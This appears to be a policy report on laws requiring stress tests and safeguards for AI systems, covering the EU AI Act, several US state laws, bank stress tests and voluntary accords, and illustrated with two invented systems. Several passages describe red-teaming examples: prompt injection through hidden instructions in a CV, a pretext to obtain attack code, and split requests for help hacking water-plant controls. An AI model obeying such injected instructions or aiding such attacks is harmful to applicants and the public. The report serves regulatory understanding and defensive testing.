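# Stress testing and technical safeguards required by law for AI systems

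## What it means to require stress tests and safeguards by law

A stress test deliberately puts an AI system under harsh, rare or hostile conditions to find where and how it fails. A technical safeguard is a measure built into or around the system that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on its outputs or a function that stops it mid-task. Developers have used both voluntarily for years, and some laws now require them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, and California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The duties vary considerably, but they share the idea that a developer should look for the worst its product can do before anyone else finds it, fix what it can, and be able to show that it did so.

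This report uses two invented products as examples from here on. Model A is a general-purpose frontier model, one of the most capable of its generation. It answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks on its own. Its developer sells access to the public and to other companies, which build their own products on it. System B reads job applicants' CVs, predicts how well each applicant would do the job, and ranks them. Employers buy it from a software company and interview the applicants ranked near the top.

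### Stress tests, ordinary tests and audits

An ordinary test measures average performance in expected use. The makers of System B might run it on several thousand old applications from people who got the job, compare its predictions with how those people performed, and find it right 90% of the time. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it can conceal differences between groups. The tool could be right 92% of the time for a majority group that makes up four in five of those people, but only 82% of the time for everyone else, and still average 90%. The figure also covers only applications that resemble the old ones.

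Stress testers would start by giving System B unusual applications, such as CVs with ten-year career gaps, clumsy machine translation or many foreign qualifications, and look for the point at which the rankings stop making sense. They would mainly produce a list of failures, with the conditions that cause each one.

Adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, is a stress test in which people or programs act as an opponent trying to make the system cause harm. A tester of System B might play an applicant who hides a line of white text in a CV, instructing the software to rank it first. A tester of Model A might pose as a security teacher to get a working attack program from it. Many other stress tests don't involve an opponent, such as sending System B ten times the usual number of applications on a Monday morning.

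In an audit, an independent party examines whether a developer's systems, practices and claims meet a stated standard. Auditors may run their own tests or only read the records of the developer's tests. Either way, they compare the developer with the standard, so a dangerous product can pass if the standard is weak. A red team does not need to be independent, since one employed by the developer can still find a serious flaw.

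### Test, safeguard, retest

Legal mandates rely on a cycle in which testers find a failure and engineers add a safeguard to reduce it. Testers then measure the residual risk, which is the risk that remains, and someone decides whether it is acceptable.

Suppose testers send Model A 200 disguised requests for help in breaking into the control software of a water plant, and it gives useful help with 30 of them (15%). The developer adds a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and only 2 of the same 200 requests (1%) now succeed. Because the engineers tuned the filter on those requests, the testers write 200 new ones with the filter in mind, and 11 succeed. The residual risk is therefore nearer 5.5% per attempt than 1%, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.945²⁰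 ≈ 0.68). The testers also have to count false refusals, the harmless requests that the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would remove the residual risk but make the product unusable.

Whether 5.5% is tolerable is a judgment that measurement alone can't settle. It depends on how bad the harm would be, how many people are likely to try, what other obstacles they face and how the public benefits from the model. It helps to set a pass mark, which is a result, fixed before the test, that a system must reach to be released or kept in use. Without one, a company with a launch date can find reasons to call 5.5% low. A law that requires a test and a safeguard but doesn't address the pass mark leaves that judgment to the company.

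### Two families of harm

Harms to public safety include help with weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a system. In April 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that central banks and regulators must quickly understand a new model from the AI company Anthropic that could pose major dangers to cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). By July the Bank said that frontier models in general were increasingly able to find and exploit software flaws at scale and over several stages of an attack, according to the summary in MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026).

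Harms to human rights include discrimination, invasion of privacy and sexual imagery made without consent. Amazon found discrimination in a tool much like System B. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the company had trained an experimental program to score job applicants, using ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Amazon's engineers made it neutral to that word and some others, but could not guarantee that it would not sort candidates unfairly in some other way, and the company dropped the project. In terms of the cycle, the engineers had found a failure and added a safeguard, but could not show that the residual risk was low.

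The two families need different tests, largely for statistical reasons. Suppose Model A gives a seriously dangerous answer once in a million ordinary conversations. A tester would have to sample about three million conversations at random for a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer (the rule of thumb is three divided by the probability). Random sampling is therefore close to useless, and testers have to search for the failure deliberately, using expert knowledge and many attempts. One confirmed dangerous answer is enough to count as a finding, since a single person with that answer might do great damage.

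A single case shows almost nothing about System B, because any one rejected applicant may have been a poor fit. The harm is a pattern across many applicants. Suppose the tool puts forward 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, chance alone could move the measured gap by about 12 percentage points either way, so testers could not distinguish a six-point gap from chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, which is small enough to detect the gap. Testers need large samples, some record of which group each applicant belongs to, and a decision about how large a gap is too large.

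The two categories overlap somewhat. For example, someone who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate violates the classmate's rights on purpose, so testing for that harm is more like red teaming than counting errors across groups.

### The comparison with banks

For over a decade, bank supervisors have run stress tests that appear compulsory, and they control far more of the process than AI regulators do. The Bank of England defines a concurrent stress test as one that applies a common adverse scenario to many banks' balance sheets at the same time. It has run such tests since 2014 and now expects to hold a full one every other year.

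The Bank of England writes the scenario for its bank stress tests itself. In the scenario in *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), trade fragments and gas prices rise by 300%. UK output falls by 5%, unemployment peaks at 8.5%, house prices drop by 28% and the Bank's own interest rate reaches 8%. The scenario was meant to be "severe but plausible", not a forecast. The Bank makes its scenarios harsher when risks are building up in the financial system, so that banks hold more capital before a downturn and can draw on it during one. Seven banking groups, which together account for 75% of lending to the UK economy, estimated how the scenario would affect them over five years, and the Bank made its own estimates alongside theirs.

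Supervisors judge every bank by the same measures. The main one is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, as a share of the bank's assets weighted by risk. Supervisors compare the ratio's lowest point with a hurdle rate, the level of capital they expect a bank to maintain in the scenario. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined ratio fell from 14.5% to 11%, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that no lender needed to strengthen its capital, Mortgage Solutions (2025) reported.

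Supervisors then use the results to help set capital buffers for each bank and for the system. The Bank of England also weighs a bank's governance and risk management, and accepts that no stress test can capture every risk and that results depend on models and assumptions. The last step of the cycle therefore still requires judgment, and a public body makes that judgment.

The US Federal Reserve keeps even more control, since it feeds the banks' data into supervisory models that it develops or selects. Its 2026 test projected losses of nearly $708 billion across 32 large banks and a fall in their combined capital ratio from 12.8% to 11.2% (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank's result normally determines the size of the "stress capital buffer" it must hold. But a regulator can apparently keep the test and suspend this consequence, since the Fed said that the 2026 results would not affect capital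 requirements, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

AI rules usually hand most of these decisions to the developer:

| Decision | Bank stress tests | AI rules, usually |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the scenario | The supervisor | The developer, within types of risk that the law names |
| Who produces the results | Banks and supervisor together in the UK; the supervisor, from banks' data, in the US | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
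| What the test measures | Capital, on a common scale | Whatever the developer selects as suitable |
| Who sets the pass mark | The supervisor | The developer |
| Who acts on the result | The supervisor, who can demand more capital | The developer, who decides on release; a regulator may step in later |

For example, the EU requires high-risk systems, including hiring tools such as System B, to be tested against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, chooses metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

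Some of this difference is hard to avoid. Banks measure their losses in money, and losses on mortgages and bonds both reduce the same capital. There is no common scale for adding a leaked password to an unfair rejection letter. Secrecy also matters more in testing AI. The Bank of England can publish its scenario in advance because a bank still has to hold real capital against it, whereas a developer that has the exact test prompts can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness. The developer also often knows the system better than any official does. The drawback is that results are hard to compare, because two companies can each report that their model passed after testing for different things and setting different pass marks.

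### The Treasury Committee and the Bank of England

On 20 January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to start running stress tests specific to AI. Neither was running them, although about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. The Committee, whose MPs scrutinise the finance ministry and the financial regulators, had spent almost a year on its inquiry. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), drew on 84 written submissions and on letters from six large AI and cloud companies, and concluded that regulators were not doing enough (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

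Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) lists the Committee's concerns, including opaque credit decisions, the exclusion of vulnerable customers, and the chance that automated traders would copy one another and deepen a crash. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

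Unlike the tests that AI laws require, the proposed tests would stress-test firms to prepare them for market shocks set off by AI. Such a test could show whether a bank can keep making payments during an AI-assisted attack, but not whether Model A can carry out such an attack. The Committee could only recommend the tests, because a select committee cannot impose duties on regulators.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI. The letter said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also analysing how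 AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, so that its broader stress tests would cover a wide range of outcomes. It was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might herd and make a market shock worse. Breeden wrote that, on the evidence at the time, financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

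Bailey's warning about the Anthropic model came thirteen days later. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided. The exercise then under way, on private markets, already included a fall in the value of AI companies. By 26 November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was reporting that frontier AI made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and it cited recent incidents showing how hard AI agents are to control.

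The Bank has since partly met the Committee's request. It will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational stress test and examine how firms respond and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The operational test is looser than the one for bank capital. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes it as exploratory, and the large firms that the Bank invites can decline to take part.

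## Which legal duties apply to which AI systems

The Bank of England's operational test is voluntary, and many government rules for AI developers don't include a compulsory test either. Some laws require a company to test its product. Others require it only to publish how it tests or to hire an independent auditor, and several well-publicised agreements are not legally enforceable. A developer can be subject to safety laws in three US states without having to run any particular test.

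A testing duty requires a company to run tests, though the law may describe them only broadly. A disclosure duty requires it to publish its methods and results but lets it choose the methods. An audit duty adds an independent check on the company's conduct. A voluntary commitment depends on the signatories' goodwill and concern for their reputations.

### Start with the scope and the definitions

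The opening articles of a statute usually determine whether a company has a duty. They define where the law applies, which company roles it covers, and what triggers the duty (normally a system's purpose or the amount of computation used to train it). The starting date is often at the end of the statute, and in the EU a later law has changed that date.

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider has no office there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people inside it use the system's output. The Act therefore applies to a Californian company that sells Model A in Germany and to a recruiter in Zurich who runs System B to fill jobs in Milan.

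A provider is a body that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that makes System B is a provider and the employers who buy it are deployers, but an employer that commissioned its own ranking tool could be both. The Act exempts purely military systems. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for trials in real-world conditions, so most of the Act's duties begin when a product is sold or first used.

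### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act's broadest testing duty applies to high-risk systems. These include systems for purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and judge the residual risk acceptable. It must also test the system against preset metrics and thresholds during development, and in any event before putting it on the market. The risk analysis must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, if the provider of System B can foresee that managers will use the system to choose people for redundancy, the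 analysis must cover that use even though the manual mentions only hiring.

Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to withstand errors and inconsistencies in its inputs, and its provider must take suitable measures against attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't use the term "red teaming", but a provider would struggle to show that System B resists instructions hidden in a CV without testing it on CVs that contain them.

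Article 27 requires certain deployers to write an assessment before they first use a system, but not to test the system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city hospital that bought System B would have to write such an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

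None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as System B and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing-industry trade body. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators attributed the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of the national bodies that were to check compliance. Even after the new dates, the Act will generally apply to a system that was already on sale only if its design changes significantly, so an old version of System B could remain uncovered for years.

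The Omnibus also made bias testing easier. Bias testers need sensitive data such as ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts its use. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extended that permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

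Another amendment, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps sold for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not fitted reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account. The ban does not expressly require testing, but in practice a provider can hardly demonstrate that a safeguard works, or find out whether an outcome is reproducible, without trying to produce the forbidden images or a lawful substitute.

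### The most capable models in the EU

General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities are among the most advanced, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires red-teaming more plainly than any other law discussed here. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty is wider than those in the American laws on frontier models because systemic risk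 includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and public security. The article doesn't specify how many attacks testers must attempt, which attacks they must use, or what result counts as a pass.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone them, so EU law currently requires testing for Model A but not for System B.

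Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to show compliance until an official European standard is ready. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must still run adversarial tests and show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

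The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. Signatories of that chapter promise to write a safety framework, set in advance the levels of risk they will accept, evaluate each model against those levels, and send the Commission a report when they release the model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

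### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier models, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

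The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination, however many people it affects.

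SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Each large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten matters, including how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations, and how it uses third parties to check both. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers with lower revenues must publish a much shorter report, with facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

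Those provisions do not specify a test, so this is mainly a disclosure duty, but the developer must also "comply with" the framework it publishes. Suppose Model A's developer writes that biologists will spend 500 hours trying to get weapons advice from each new model. If it then releases a model after only 50 hours of this testing, it has broken the law. If it had written only that experts would "assess biological risk by appropriate means", a violation would be very hard to prove. The law thus gives cautious developers a reason to write vaguely. Publication discourages this because outsiders can compare one company's framework with another's, and the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

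*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design. It argues that because AI changes so fast, fixing rules too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, so that government bodies can check it and write better rules later. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether the evidence is checked. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted version only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties.

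New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it, so readers need the amended version to check the duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes align the act with California's. The act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish their frameworks, so it too is a disclosure law. Some sources still give old figures. A law-firm summary from July 2026, for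 example, lists a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people, both of which appear to come from the repealed text.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year start on 1 January 2028.

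In Illinois, the auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the act, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. Even this audit doesn't amount to a testing duty, because the developer decides how much testing to promise. If Model A's developer had promised 500 hours of biological testing and done only 50, the auditor could discover the shortfall, but a developer that promised very little testing could do very little and still pass.

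### Colorado's retreat on discrimination

Colorado has repealed and replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the best-known such state law in the US. The 2024 law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination from 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April 2026 because of a pending lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

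The new law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance and several other areas. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* includes rankings and scores that assist a decision about a person, which describes System B. But the duties are mostly to document the tool, tell people about it, and respect certain consumer rights, and the law has no general requirement to test for bias.

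The narrower statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The draft rules that the state's Department of Law issued in October kept that date. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least another twelve months. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that the attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, an offer that would not bind future enforcement.

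Older rules elsewhere are stricter about hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary. Under California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, a company's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test, although the regulations don't require it.

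### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The US has no federal statute that requires developers to stress-test frontier models. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a classified process for identifying the most capable models and a framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release (reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order mentions no consequences for a company that declines, which could leave agencies room to create incentives.

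On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". On 3 December the White House task force and the companies agreed deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including the end of the month for hiring auditors, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI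 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, a company could leave the accord or hire an undemanding auditor without breaking the law.

Three proposals in Congress would replace these arrangements with binding ones, and none of them had passed by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would run the tests:

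- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on independent verification organisations and would not create binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

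Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already treat the order's voluntary process as close to a requirement. A new president or a new policy could change that, whereas changing a statute would need another vote.

### Other countries and the European convention

China comes closest to prescribing the test itself. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, describes how to test a service with banks of questions and samples of its output, and sets numerical pass marks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials draw on it when reviewing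 a provider's filing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble launching.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of very large models, defined by a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. For "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring tools, the act also requires risk management, user protection and human oversight. A developer could hardly assess a model's risks without some testing, but the act leaves the form of that testing fairly open.

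The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 16, its parties must take measures that, where appropriate, require testing of AI systems before first use and after significant changes. The convention binds governments, not companies, so a country that ratifies it has to turn the clause into domestic rules. The phrase "where appropriate" gives the country wide latitude in doing so.

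The UK has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models only if their developers agree.

### Classifying Model A, System B and a shop's chatbot

The table lists the main binding rules. "Frontier thresholds" means more than 10²⁶ operations of training and more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
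| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | High-risk system | Test against metrics set in advance; withstand errors and attacks | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Use of a high-risk system by a public body or certain private ones | Assess effects on rights, on paper | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Run and document adversarial tests | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
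| EU ban on intimate imagery without consent | System made for it, or foreseeably able to produce it | Don't market the former; fit effective safeguards to the latter | 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; publish assessment results | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Publish a framework | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor | 1 January 2028 |
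| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tool that materially influences important decisions | Give notice and documentation | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tool | Have a yearly independent bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could shape opinion | Carry out a security assessment | August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Very large model, or high-impact use | Assess and reduce risks | 22 January 2026 |

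Suppose Model A took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer is a Californian company with revenues of $2 billion and customers in the EU. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires the developer to run adversarial tests. California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. New York adds a similar duty in January 2027, and Illinois requires an audit from January 2028. If the developer also signed the White House accord, it has promised an audit before then.

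The duties that apply depend on the model's computation and the developer's revenue. If Model A had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be above the EU's threshold but below all three American thresholds. If it had used the original amount of computation but its developer had revenues of $200 million, California would require the short report but no framework. The developer's EU duties would be the same, because Article 55 has no revenue threshold.

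System B falls under none of the frontier laws, since its maker has not trained a frontier model. In the EU it is a high-risk system, so the provider must meet Articles 9 and 15 from December 2027. Article 27 normally does not apply to a private employer that uses it. Colorado will require documents and notices from January 2027. In December 2026, New York City's audit rule is therefore the only one in the table that clearly requires someone to measure how System B treats different groups, and it applies only to jobs and applicants with a connection to the city.

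If a shoe shop builds a customer-service chatbot on Model A, the duties attached to the model stay with Model A's developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than a shoe shop would use. But if the shop puts the chatbot into service under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system. If it rents a finished chatbot from a supplier, it is usually only a deployer.

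The difference matters less here because answering questions about sizes and returns is not a high-risk use. The main duty is in Article 50, which requires the provider to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026 (Cobalt, 2026). No rule in the table requires the shop to stress-test the chatbot for bad advice or leaked addresses, though ordinary consumer and data protection law still applies. If the shop started using the chatbot to screen applicants for Christmas jobs, however, the chatbot would become a high-risk system, and from December 2027 the shop could have to run the same tests as the makers of System B.

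## Setting the scenarios, measures and pass marks

Before testing, a company has to decide what it is looking for, how it will measure the result, and what result is good enough for release. Otherwise, people who already know the result can choose a pass mark to fit it.

Suppose testers find that Model A gives useful help with 4% of disguised requests for attack code. If the developer set no limit beforehand, somebody will defend the result by pointing out that a rival's model helps with 6%, or that most of the harmful answers were clumsy. Either argument may be right, but nobody would have looked for it if the result had been 0.5%.

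A company can still change a safety standard after writing it down. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives an example from Anthropic. The company had set a security standard for models above a certain level of capability, which covered theft of the model by insiders as well as outsiders. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insiders from the standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had revised its view of the threat. Campos suspected that it had also found the protection harder to build than expected, but still thought an open change was better than a broken promise. People outside the company can't tell which explanation is right, and a change made months earlier would have raised much less suspicion.

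### From uses to scenarios

The provider starts by listing the system's intended uses. System B's list is short because employers use it only to rank applicants for a vacancy, then interview those near the top. The provider then lists reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This concept comes from product safety law and covers carelessness as well as malice. A recruiter with 600 applications may never open the ones ranked below 20. An employer may give System B CVs in a language the provider never tested. An applicant may hide instructions in a CV. The provider doesn't have to predict extremely unlikely events, but it can't use a manual that nobody follows as an excuse for ignoring foreseeable misuse.

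Model A has too many uses to list, so its developer also has to work from kinds of harm. The safety chapter of the EU's Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to consider the four fixed risks and to search for others. It suggests using incident databases, expert interviews and consultation with vulnerable groups, and requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

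For each use or misuse, the company then names who could be harmed and how, and turns the harm into a scenario. "Cyberattack" is only a category. A scenario for Model A might read as follows:

> Two competent programmers who know nothing about industrial equipment buy ordinary access to Model A. Over a month they ask it to find a flaw in a water plant's control software and write code to exploit it, splitting the work into innocent-looking requests. The plant loses control of its chlorine dosing for six hours.

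Testers can design a test from this scenario. They need ordinary access, a month's worth of attempts, requests split into pieces, and a copy of the control software to try the code on. They don't need to test whether Model A could help a military cyber unit, because that would be a separate scenario with a different pass mark.

The Code calls for scenarios but leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. Campos still expected the provision on scenarios to have one of the Code's larger effects. Companies had almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, so critics could not tell whether a threshold was too high.

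### Scenarios from a rights impact assessment

Engineers can usually imagine what a hacker might do, but may know little about how a hiring tool affects a carer returning to work. A rights impact assessment is a structured way to find out. In November 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a four-part method for these assessments, HUDERIA, to accompany its convention on AI. Governments and companies can use it voluntarily.

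The first is an analysis of context, in which assessors look at where people will use the system, how its makers designed it and what data they used, and decide whether the risks justify a fuller assessment. For System B, they would note that it affects people's livelihoods and learned from past hiring decisions.

The second part is engaging with the people affected. Suppose a disability organisation tells System B's provider that some blind applicants write CVs with software that produces an unusual layout. The provider now has a scenario its engineers would probably have missed, in which System B misreads the layout, loses two jobs from an applicant's history and ranks the applicant 80th instead of 10th.

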